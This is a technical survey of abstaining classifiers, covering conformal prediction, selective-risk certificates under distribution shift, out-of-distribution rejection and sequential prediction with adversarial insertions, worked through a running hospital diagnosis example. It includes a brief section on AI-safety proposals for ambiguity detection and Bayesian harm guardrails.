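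The number of patients this rule accepts depends on s. Suppose the true threshold is 50, but one infection record in ten is wrong at random. Predictions from a threshold t then differ from the records for a share 0.1 + 0.008|t − 50| of patients. The table gives the approximate share of patients the rule refers at δ = 5%, first with the general bound that El-Yaniv and Wiener use for s, and then with a simpler bound for a class of 101 whole-number thresholds.

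| Labelled patients | Referred, general bound | Referred, 101 thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 32% |
| 10,000 | 57% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 19% | 2% |

Wiener and El-Yaniv (2015), in *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification*, make agreement with f\* on every accepted patient the explicit goal. They also give a general lower bound on the acceptance rate,

$$1-B\,\theta\,(4s)^{\beta}.$$

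B and β limit how often a classifier with nearly the lowest error rate can disagree with f\*. The disagreement coefficient θ measures how fast the region of disagreement grows as the rule includes classifiers that differ more from f\*. For thresholds on a line, θ is 2. In the noisy example, B is 1.25 and β is 1, so the rule accepts at least a fraction 1 − 10s of people. The bound can be useless if two very different classifiers have nearly the same error rate, because the rule then keeps both and refers everyone on whom they differ.

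Agreement with f\* is a weak guarantee when the whole class is wrong. Suppose again that infections are bacterial below level 10 as well as above 50, this time with perfect records. The best threshold is still 50, which gives the wrong diagnosis for every patient below 10. With enough data, all the surviving thresholds are close to 50, so the doctor misdiagnoses these patients without abstaining. Under the original version-space rule, the doctor would have found that no threshold fits the records, but the agnostic rule counts the misfit as noise.

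Finding the lowest training error exactly is often too hard, so El-Yaniv and Wiener also propose an approximation. For each new patient, they retrain a support vector machine while forcing it to give that patient the opposite label. If the training error barely rises, the data provide little evidence about this patient's label, and the classifier should abstain. They call this rise the disbelief index. They compared it with the usual way of deciding when to abstain, distance from the decision boundary, using 100 training examples from each of six medical data sets. The index gave lower error rates on five and tied on the sixth. On the Pima diabetes records, rejecting more cases brought the new method's error down to zero, while the usual method's error never fell below 8%. The approximation takes much longer to run, and the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

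### Why abstaining can speed up learning

Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Fast classification rates without standard margin assumptions*, use Chow's loss, which assigns a loss of c to each abstention, and compare an abstaining classifier with the best non-abstaining classifier in a given class. If c is even slightly below 1/2, their algorithm's extra loss is at most of order (d/n) log(n/d), where n is the number of training examples and d is the VC dimension of the class. This holds whether or not the class contains the best possible rule. Without abstention, the extra error can be of order √(d/n). With d = 10 and n = 10,000, these are 0.7% and 3.2%, ignoring constants.

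The difference comes from cases where the classifiers are almost equally accurate. Suppose two classifiers disagree on 20% of patients, and on those patients one is right 51% of the time and the other 49%. A hospital would need about 10,000 disputed patients, or 50,000 patients in all, to tell which is better. If an error counts as a loss of 1 and a referral as a loss of 0.45, the hospital doesn't need to know, because even the better classifier has an expected loss of 0.49 on the disputed patients. If one classifier were right on 60% of them, following it would be better than referring, but about 100 disputed patients would be enough to identify it.

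Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy build on earlier work showing that, for squared error, averaging two well-chosen classifiers is enough to learn quickly. If the labels are 0 and 1, the average is 1/2 wherever the two classifiers disagree, and they interpret 1/2 as an abstention. This has a practical advantage over the unanimity rule, which refers a patient if any one of perhaps thousands of surviving classifiers disagrees with the rest. But the bound is still relative to the best classifier in the class, so if that classifier misdiagnoses everyone below level 10, the hospital may do so too without violating the bound.

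### Weighted votes without a prior

Freund, Mansour and Schapire (2004), in *Generalization bounds for averaged classifiers*, let every classifier vote instead of choosing which to keep. A classifier h with training error ε̂(h) gets the weight w(h) = exp(−ηε̂(h)), where η is a constant that the user sets. For each patient, they compare the total weights on the two sides:

$$\hat\ell(x)=\frac1\eta\ln\frac{\sum_{h(x)=+1}w(h)}{\sum_{h(x)=-1}w(h)}.$$

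The algorithm predicts the label with more weight if ℓ̂(x) is above Δ or below −Δ, and otherwise abstains.

Let ℓ(x) be the same quantity calculated from the classifiers' true error rates. Changing one of the m training patients changes each classifier's training error by at most 1/m, so it can't move ℓ̂(x) by more than 2/m. The value therefore hardly depends on which patients the hospital happened to see. If

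$$\Delta=2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(\sqrt2/\delta)}{m}}+\frac{\eta}{8m},$$

then with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a share δ of patients get a label that differs from the one ℓ(x) would give. The size of the class doesn't appear in this result.

For example, if m = 1,000, δ = 5% and η = 20, then Δ = 0.118 and one side needs about 10.6 times the weight of the other. Suppose ten classifiers have a training error of 10% and 90 have a training error of 30%. The last column shows what the unanimity rule would do with a margin of 2s = 12.9 points, which keeps only the ten classifiers with 10% error.

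| Good classifiers' votes | Other classifiers' votes | Weight ratio | Weighted vote | Unanimity among the good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all bacterial | evenly split | 13.1 | diagnose | diagnose |
| all bacterial | all viral | 6.1 | refer | diagnose |
| eight bacterial, two viral | evenly split | 3.1 | refer | refer |

Let ε be the error rate of the best classifier in the class. With suitable settings, the algorithm misdiagnoses at most about 2ε of all patients and abstains on at most about 5ε, plus terms that shrink as m grows. If the best classifier errs on 10% of patients, the algorithm could misdiagnose up to about 20% and refer up to about 50%.

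The factor of 2 is unavoidable. Suppose all the classifiers are right on the same 90% of patients, and on the other 10% each is independently right a little less than half the time. Each classifier errs on just over 5% of all patients, but the majority vote is wrong on nearly 10%. The vote can also do much better than the best single classifier. If one classifier errs on an eighth of patients and the others each err on a quarter, but for every patient three quarters of the others are right, the vote is always right.

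With 100 classifiers, δ = 5% and η growing as the fourth root of m, the limit on abstentions starts to apply only at about 90 million labelled patients. Freund and colleagues point out that users don't have to rely on it, because they can measure the abstention rate directly on unlabelled cases.

The weights look like a Bayesian posterior. Under the one-coin conversion that Grünwald and Langford studied, with a fixed noise rate of 10%, each training error divides a classifier's posterior probability by 9. The weights match this posterior when η = 2.2m, or about 2,200 for m = 1,000 patients. With η = 20, the algorithm uses a posterior tempered to less than 1% of its usual strength. At η = 2.2m, Δ could never fall below 0.27, no matter how much data there was, so the algorithm would abstain unless the two sides had very different training errors.

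The two methods also justify the weights differently. Freund and colleagues assume only that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, so they don't need the true model to come from a prior. They treat the weights as part of the algorithm. For infinite classes, they add a starting distribution over classifiers, which works like a prior in the calculation, but they don't assume it describes the world.

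### Sets of priors and distributions

A Bayesian who can't settle on one prior can use several. A credal set is a convex set of probability distributions that the analyst considers plausible. A credal classifier abstains when distributions in the set lead to different labels. With a rejection cost, the hospital can apply Chow's rule under each distribution and issue a diagnosis only if every distribution leads to the same one.

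Take the set of all priors worth two imaginary patients, with any split between bacterial and viral. The uniform prior is the member with one of each. After k bacterial cases in n, the probability that the next case is bacterial ranges from k/(n + 2) to (k + 2)/(n + 2). At c = 0.2:

| Earlier bacterial cases | Uniform prior | Range over the set | Uniform prior's decision | Credal decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
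| 4 of 4 | 0.83 | 0.67 to 1.00 | diagnose | refer |
| 9 of 10 | 0.83 | 0.75 to 0.92 | diagnose | refer |
| 19 of 20 | 0.91 | 0.86 to 0.95 | diagnose | diagnose |

The set of priors makes the hospital more careful when it has seen few patients, but it doesn't help if all the members share a false assumption. Suppose the statistician in the two-region hospital uses this set with the one-coin model. After 10,000 patients and 1,000 wrong labels, the estimated error rate ranges from 9.998% to 10.018%, so at c = 0.15 every member accepts every label in both regions, as the one-coin model did with a single prior.

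*Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (Javanmardi, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) combines credal sets with prediction sets. It calls a credal set valid if it contains the true label distribution for the input. Given a valid credal set, the method assigns each label a probability of being included in the prediction set. It chooses these probabilities to make the prediction set as small as possible on average while achieving the required coverage under every distribution in the credal set. This guarantees coverage for each individual input.

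Suppose the probability of a bacterial infection lies between 0.7 and 0.9 and the target is 90%. The worst case is 0.7, so the method always includes "bacterial" and includes "viral" two thirds of the time (0.7 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.9). A hospital that accepts only one-label sets would diagnose a third of such patients. If the model gave a single, correct probability of 0.8, the method would include "viral" half the time and the hospital would diagnose half of them.

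It is usually impossible to verify that a credal set is valid, so Javanmardi and colleagues also calibrate the required level of coverage on held-out data. The coverage for an input is then at least the target with high probability over the data, but the exceptions could be concentrated in a small group. The method also needs calibration examples with known label distributions instead of single labels. Photographs labelled by many people, like those in CIFAR-10H, approximate these distributions, but a hospital normally records one infection per patient.

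### Ambiguous training data and harmful actions

Some AI safety researchers want systems that ask a person whenever their training leaves the right answer open. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) calls this problem inductive ambiguity identification. It illustrates the problem with a well-known parable in which the US army trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks had been photographed on sunny days and all the American ones on cloudy days, so the network learned to detect brightness.

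A KWIK learner whose hypothesis class included both "tank type" and "brightness" would abstain on a bright picture of an American tank and request its label. If the class included only brightness, the learner would confidently classify the tank as Soviet. Taylor and colleagues therefore see the assumption that the class contains a correct hypothesis as a serious obstacle. Another is the lack of efficient KWIK algorithms for complex classes. An agnostic version of KWIK exists, but even for linear hypotheses the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Taylor and colleagues also consider conformal prediction, but object that 95% coverage isn't enough when a single error could be very harmful. Ideally, they write, a learner would detect patterns that none of its hypotheses can explain and flag its own predictions as unreliable.

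*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to an AI system's actions. A guardrail estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm, and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. Suppose one of several competing theories is right, but we don't know which. The average of their estimates may understate the danger, but the highest estimate is never below the right theory's. Since some theories are much more plausible than others, the guardrail considers only those with enough posterior probability.

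To decide which theories to consult, it ranks them from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its posterior probability is at least a share α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Suppose there are three theories and the guardrail blocks actions with a harm probability above 10%:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm | Kept at α = 1% | Kept at α = 10% |
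|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 1% | yes | yes |
| 2 | 25% | 5% | yes | yes |
| 3 | 5% | 60% | yes | no |

The average harm probability is 5%, so a guardrail that used the posterior average would allow the action. A guardrail that uses the highest estimate blocks the action at α = 1%, where that estimate is 60%, but allows it at α = 10%, where the estimate is 5%.

The guarantee holds because, if the true theory has prior probability π, the chance that its posterior ever falls below δπ is at most δ. So if α is less than δπ, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail always keeps the true theory, and the guardrail's highest estimate is never below the true probability of harm. The observations needn't be independent or come from one fixed distribution. But with 1,024 equally probable theories and δ = 5%, α has to be below 1 in 20,480, so very improbable theories can block an action.

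Bengio and colleagues tested this on a simulated ten-lever slot machine that exploded if it paid out too much. The agent started with a uniform prior that included the true payout pattern. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as the posterior average. The experiment shows that caution can reduce reward, but it doesn't test the guardrail when the model class excludes the true payout pattern.

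Bengio and colleagues state that their bounds need a true theory with some prior weight. In the two-region hospital, a guardrail may have no such theory. Suppose it considers 100 theories, each with the same error rate for every patient, from 1% to 100% in whole points, and all equally probable at first. After 10,000 patients, 1,000 of them mislabelled, only the 9%, 10% and 11% theories have a posterior probability above 1 in 20,000. The most cautious estimate for a patient in region B is therefore 11%, so a guardrail with a limit of 15% would allow the diagnosis, although the true risk is 42%. As an open problem, Bengio and colleagues suggest bounds based on partial explanations, which might not need any single theory to describe the whole world correctly.

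## When deployment data differ from calibration data

Conformal and certified methods need new cases to resemble the calibration cases, although, unlike a Bayesian guardrail, they don't need a true theory. Suppose region B, the patients who have taken antibiotics, grows from 20% to 50% of the hospital's patients. The classifier still mislabels 2% of patients in region A and 42% in region B. A hospital that accepts every label therefore errs on 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 42% = 22% of patients instead of 10%. With 100 errors among 1,000 earlier patients, it could have certified an error rate of at most 12%, but that bound no longer holds. A hospital that accepts labels only in region A still gets 2% of them wrong, but it now refers half of all patients instead of a fifth.

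### Which changes a rule survives

Selective risk is the average risk of the accepted patients, so it can change if the mix of accepted patients or their individual risks change. The table adds two more changes. For the third row, suppose that a tenth of region A's patients are over 80, and the classifier mislabels 11% of them and 1% of the others.

| Change | Selective risk, accept everyone | Selective risk, accept A only |
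|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 2% |
| Region B grows to 50% of patients | 22% | 2% |
| Over-80s grow to half of region A | 13.2% | 6% |
| Error rate in region A rises to 10% | 16.4% | 10% |

The second and third rows are examples of covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the label probabilities for each input stay the same. No covariate shift can raise the selective risk above the highest risk of any accepted patient. With the true probabilities, Chow's rule accepts only patients whose risk is at most c, so its selective risk stays at or below c whatever the mix. A certificate for an average is weaker. If the hospital had certified a 5% error rate for region A, the certificate would still hold after region B grew, but not after region A's patients became older.

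Marginal coverage can also fail when the regions' shares of patients change. At ε = 15%, the conformal rule with the one-coin score and pooled calibration accepts every label. When region B grows, the rule's coverage falls from 90% to 78%, below the guaranteed 85%. Calibrating each region separately avoids this, because region B's growth doesn't change the mix of patients within either region.

None of this helps in the last row, where the label probabilities themselves change. *Know When to Abstain* also distinguishes covariate shift from semantic shift, which typically brings in new classes. For example, if patients with fungal infections appeared, both of the hospital's labels would be wrong for them.

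### Reweighting the calibration patients

If the hospital knows how the mix has changed, it can correct for it. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each calibration patient by w(x), the probability of input x among new patients divided by its probability among calibration patients. The conformal p-value becomes

$$p_y=\frac{w(x)+\sum_{i:\ \alpha_i\ge\alpha(x,y)}w(x_i)}{w(x)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i)}.$$

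In the hospital, w is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 in region A and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 in region B. Among 1,000 calibration patients, the 16 errors in region A count as 10 and the 84 in region B count as 210. The weighted error rate is 22%, which is correct for the new mix, and the hospital needed no new labels to calculate it. With the one-coin score, the other label's p-value rises from 10% to about 22% for everyone, so at ε = 15% the hospital now refers all its patients. Reweighting has restored the coverage guarantee, but it can't make the score distinguish between the regions.

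The method needs w only up to a constant factor, and the hospital can estimate it from unlabelled records. Every kind of new patient must also have had some chance of appearing in the calibration data. Finally, the method assumes that label probabilities given the input have stayed the same, which the hospital can't check from unlabelled records. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also covers the opposite case, where label proportions change but each infection looks the same as before, as might happen in an epidemic. The weights then depend on the label instead of the input.

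Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wings. They resampled the test data to create a covariate shift and repeated the experiment 5,000 times. Ordinary conformal intervals with a 90% target contained 82.2% of the outcomes, and weighted intervals with the true weights contained 90.8%. Weighting made coverage vary more between trials, because the intervals depended heavily on a few cases with large weights. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², which gives 640 for the hospital's 1,000 patients.

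The weighted guarantee is still an average over calibration sets. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) studies guarantees for the user's own calibration set, and shows how pessimistic such guarantees can be if they depend on the largest weight. In its example, the weight w is about 21 in one small region and 0.99 elsewhere. A bound that scales with the largest weight is as loose as if the calibration set were about 21 times smaller, though by the rule of thumb the effective sample size falls by less than a quarter.

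### Errors in the weights

Suppose the hospital wrongly estimates that region B makes up 40% of its new patients. Its weights are then 0.75 and 2, and it estimates an error rate of 18% for accepting everyone, when the true rate is 22%. More generally, let S be 1 for an accepted patient and L be 1 for a wrong label. If ŵ is the estimated weight, then

$$\big|\,\mathbb E[\hat w\,S\,L]-\mathbb E[w\,S\,L]\,\big|\le\mathbb E\big[\,|\hat w-w|\,S\,\big],$$

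where the averages are over the calibration distribution. The estimated share of patients with a wrong diagnosis can be off by at most the average weight error among accepted patients.

*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) gives a certificate that accounts for error in the estimated weights. For an error limit α, each accepted wrong label scores 1 − α and each accepted correct label scores −α, as in the stability method for selective risk. If the weights are exact, the weighted average of these scores must be at most zero. If the weights are estimated, an upper confidence bound on that average must be at most −ρ, where ρ bounds the average weight error among accepted patients.

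This margin can require a lot of data. If the hospital accepts only region A and wants to certify a 5% error rate, the weighted average is 0.5 × (0.02 − 0.05) = −0.015. Even with unlimited labelled data, the hospital would have to know region A's share of new patients to within 1.5 percentage points, which takes about 4,000 unlabelled records. Every accepted patient has the same weight, so the selective risk is 2% whatever that weight is, but the general test doesn't use this fact.

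Bai and Jin's certified method also extends to covariate shift. Its guarantee is exact when the weights are known, but holds only in the limit of large samples when they are estimated. Adjusting the estimated weights to balance the estimated risk across the two data sets relaxes the conditions, so that the guarantee holds in that limit if either the weights or the risk model converges to the truth.

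### Certifying an error rate and an acceptance rate

Liu and colleagues aim to certify that, among the new patients, the error rate on accepted cases is at most α and the acceptance rate is at least β. The error guarantee relies mainly on labelled calibration cases, and the acceptance guarantee mainly on unlabelled new cases. The method approves a threshold only if it can certify both.

They prove that this is impossible in general if the user knows only an upper limit on the weights. At α = β = 1/2, no valid procedure can reliably certify every feasible problem, whatever the sample size. For example, if inputs never repeat, the new distribution might favour exactly the cases the classifier gets wrong, and neither the labelled nor the unlabelled sample would show it. Their practical method therefore assumes that the weight is constant within each of a fixed number of cells chosen in advance.

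They simulated 1,024 settings, with at least 1,000 repetitions of each and an allowed failure rate of 5%:

| Method | Settings in which it certified a threshold | Settings with significantly too many false certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate with true weights | 583 | 0 |
| Certificate with estimated weights | 8 | 0 |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 40 | 40 |
| Observed rates with no safety margin | 1,024 | 662 |

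Weighted conformal prediction was not designed to provide both guarantees, so its failures don't contradict its coverage theorem. The gap between 583 and 8 shows how much knowing the weights can matter. In one setting, certifying every time took about 16,000 cases with true weights and about a million with estimated weights, although the two procedures also differed in other ways.

Liu and colleagues calibrated two language models on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and tested whether they could be certified for NewsQA, which has questions about news stories. Certification required a model to answer at least 60% of the questions with at most 10% wrong. None of the 2,000 runs produced a certificate. The NewsQA answers later suggested that this was correct, because Llama-3-8B could answer only about 5% of the questions within the 10% error limit, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash about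 21%. For Llama, the method without a safety margin approved a threshold in 99.9% of runs, and about 28% of the accepted answers were wrong.

### Groups missing from the calibration data

*False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* measures what happens when a user ignores the shift. It covers detectors of faulty machine sounds and of AI-generated images, plus simulated data with six groups that differ in difficulty. In the simulation, a random split put all six groups in both the calibration and test sets, while a grouped split calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three. The table shows how often the exact binomial certificate exceeded its error limit in 100 repetitions, compared with an allowed rate of 10%.

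| Error limit | Random split | Grouped split | Grouped split, strictest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 27% | 1% |
| 20% | 1% | 30% | 7% |

The bound and the data were the same in the first two columns, so the failures came from the split. A simple remedy, shown in the last column, is to certify a threshold for each calibration group separately and use the strictest. At the 10% limit, this cut the acceptance rate from 62% to 2%. It also gives no guarantee for a new group that is harder than all the calibration groups.

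On real data, a few difficult groups caused most of the failures. The image detector never exceeded a 20% limit when the test set contained at most one of the three hardest image generators, but it exceeded that limit in 21% of runs with two and in every run with all three. For machine sounds, one scoring method exceeded a 40% limit in 63% of the runs that tested it on valves and in none of the others.

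### Arbitrary test inputs

Another approach assumes nothing about how the new inputs differ from the training inputs, but much more about the labels. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) allows the training inputs to come from a distribution P and the test inputs from any other distribution Q. The learner knows neither distribution, but has labelled examples from P and unlabelled ones from Q. The same true classifier must label both sets, and it must belong to the class the learner considers (the realisable setting).

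The Rejectron algorithm first fits a classifier to the training data. It then searches the same class for another classifier that agrees with the first on all the training inputs but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs. It rejects every test input on which the two disagree and repeats the search on the rest until it finds no such classifier. The true classifier is a candidate in this search, so when the search stops, the errors on accepted inputs make up at most a fraction ε of the test set. The algorithm never rejects a training input, so it should reject few future inputs from the training distribution P.

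In the threshold example, the doctor's eight patients leave every threshold between 44 and 53 possible. If the doctor uses 48.5, ε is 5%, and marker levels are spread evenly from 0 to 100, no rival threshold disagrees with the doctor's on more than 4.5% of patients, so the doctor diagnoses everyone. At a new clinic, 40% of patients have levels spread evenly between 44 and 53. Thresholds near either end of that range now disagree with the doctor's on about 20% of patients, so the doctor refers the whole 40%.

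The unlabelled test inputs are essential because an adversary who found one level that the doctor misdiagnoses could send only patients with that level, and a rule fixed in advance would get them all wrong. The version-space rule would prevent these errors, but for some hypothesis classes it refers everyone even without a shift.

With n examples from each distribution and a class of VC dimension d, the guarantee with probability at least 1 − δ is

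$$\text{errors on }Q\le2\varepsilon^*,\qquad\text{rejections on }P\le\varepsilon^*,\qquad \varepsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln(2n)}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

No such guarantee sets a fixed limit on the rejection rate on Q, because Q may consist entirely of unfamiliar inputs. The rate is at most the rejection rate on P plus the total variation distance between P and Q, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. For the growth of region B, this distance is 30 percentage points. With a single marker (d = 1), n = 10,000 and δ = 5%, the bounds allow errors on up to 19% of new patients and referrals of up to 39%. With a million examples, the bounds fall to about 2% and 31%.

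The errors and rejections shrink at a rate of √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors, compared with d/n for learning without a shift. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the slower rate in general. They also show that without realisability, when the best classifier errs on a share η of cases under both distributions, the unavoidable errors and rejections can be of order √η, or roughly 10% when η is 1%, ignoring constants.

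They also warn that rejections may fall mostly on people who are poorly represented in the training data. In such cases, they recommend collecting better data or not using machine learning at all.

### A fixed cost for abstaining

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, remove the separate limit on rejections and, like Chow, assign a loss of c to each abstention. They choose the abstention rule with the smallest worst-case loss on the test inputs, where the worst case is taken over all classifiers that fit the training data. This is similar to Balsubramani's game, but it requires these classifiers to match every training label instead of using bounds on each classifier's error rate. The learner still doesn't know P or Q, and the true classifier must still belong to the class.

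The expected loss on the test set is at most

$$c\,\|P-Q\|_{\mathrm{TV}}+\frac{2d\log_2(3n)}{n}.$$

The first term is the loss from abstaining where the distributions don't overlap, and the second is the usual error from learning from n examples. For c = 0.2, a distance of 0.3, d = 1 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.06 + 0.003 = 0.063. With the same numbers, the limits from Goldwasser and colleagues allow a loss of about 0.27, which is worse than referring everyone. If an adversary alters individual test inputs, a similar bound holds with the share of altered inputs in place of the distance.

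A sharper version of the bound separates new inputs from inputs that have only become more common. If no input is more than k times as common as before, the first term disappears and the second grows by a factor of k. Patients in region B become 2.5 times as common, so the bound falls from 0.063 to about 0.007. If the problem were realisable, the hospital would hardly need to abstain because of this shift. But the hospital's classifier mislabels 42% of region B, and if those errors come from label noise, neither this guarantee nor Rejectron's applies.

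### Inserted inputs in a sequence

Patients usually arrive one at a time, so a hospital can't inspect the whole test set before making predictions. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, study a sequence of inputs in which some are independent draws from one distribution and an adversary inserts the rest. The learner isn't told which are which. It predicts or abstains on each input, then sees the true label. Every mistake counts against it, but an abstention counts only if the adversary didn't insert that input. One classifier in the class must generate all the labels, including those of inserted inputs.

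If the learner had to predict every time, the adversary could force a mistake at every step even for thresholds on a line, by always choosing a level inside the remaining gap. With abstention and a known distribution of clean inputs, a simple strategy works for thresholds:

1. For a patient inside the gap, predict the label that would leave the more probable part of the gap if it were correct. A mistake then leaves at most half of the gap's probability.
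2. Once a clean patient would fall in the gap with probability below 1/T, abstain on every patient inside it.

With 10,000 patients, the doctor makes at most 14 mistakes and abstains, on average, on less than one patient whom the adversary did not insert. The adversary can insert thousands of patients into the small remaining gap, but the doctor is not penalized for abstaining on them.

For more complex classes, Goel and colleagues measure the remaining uncertainty by the probability that the surviving classifiers can label k clean inputs in every possible way. They handle one value of k at a time, and their bound on the number of mistakes is of order d² log T. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) combines all values of k into a single weighted sum. Each mistake shrinks this sum by a constant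 factor, which reduces the bound to order d log T, with at most two expected abstentions on clean inputs. For d = 1 and a million inputs, the bound is 48 mistakes.

The problem is much harder when the clean distribution is unknown, because the learner can't tell whether many clean patients naturally fall in the gap or the adversary has put patients there. Goel and colleagues solved this case for classes of VC dimension 1 and for axis-aligned rectangles. Yu and Blanchard gave the first guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (February 2026), and Blanchard and colleagues then found the best possible trade-off. The table shows the orders of magnitude, without constants. The user chooses the exponent a, which lies between 0 and 1/3 for Yu and Blanchard and between 0 and 1 for the last row.

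| Result | Clean distribution | Mistakes | Expected abstentions on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | known | d² log T | d |
| Blanchard and colleagues | known | d log T | at most 2 |
| Yu and Blanchard | unknown | T³ᵃ | d²T¹⁻ᵃ, times logarithms |
| Blanchard and colleagues | unknown | Tᵃ | dT¹⁻ᵃ |

For d = 1 and a million inputs, Yu and Blanchard's method gives about 32,000 errors of each kind when the two kinds are balanced, and the later method gives about 1,000 of each. A matching lower bound shows that, for some classes, no learner can improve on the last row by more than a constant factor. Knowing the clean distribution can therefore reduce the mistakes from roughly a thousand to a few dozen.

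When the distribution is known, the adversary can react to the learner's earlier decisions, but the last two rows assume that it fixes all the insertions in advance. Similar results against a reactive adversary exist for some structured classes, such as linear classifiers, but Yu and Blanchard did not resolve the general case. Unlike a KWIK learner, the learner can do nearly as well without seeing the labels of inputs on which it abstained.

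### What a Bayesian model can add

All of these methods assume something about the shift. Weighted methods assume that the probability of each label given the input stays the same, and the methods for arbitrary inputs assume that some classifier in the chosen model class labels every input correctly. A Bayesian can instead specify how the label probabilities might change.

Suppose the hospital opens a clinic for patients from region A. The statistician gives a 90% probability to the old error rate of 2%, and a 10% probability to a new strain of infection that makes half of the classifier's labels wrong. Before any outcomes arrive, the predicted error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50% = 6.8%, so at c = 0.15 the clinic accepts the labels. If one of the first five labels is wrong, the prediction rises to about 10% and the clinic still accepts. If two are wrong, it rises to about 45% and the clinic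 refers everyone. An exact bound on the clinic's own data would need 59 error-free patients to certify a 5% limit, but the Bayesian can act after five patients because the model already specifies the error rate that a new strain would cause.

The same model can miss a change that it wasn't built to include. Suppose there is no new strain, but 5% of the clinic's patients take a new drug, and the classifier mislabels all of these patients. The overall error rate is then 6.9%. After 1,000 patients and 69 errors, the posterior probability that nothing has changed is close to 1, because 6.9% is much closer to 2% than to 50%. The model therefore predicts a 2% error rate for every patient, and the clinic keeps accepting wrong labels for everyone who takes the drug.
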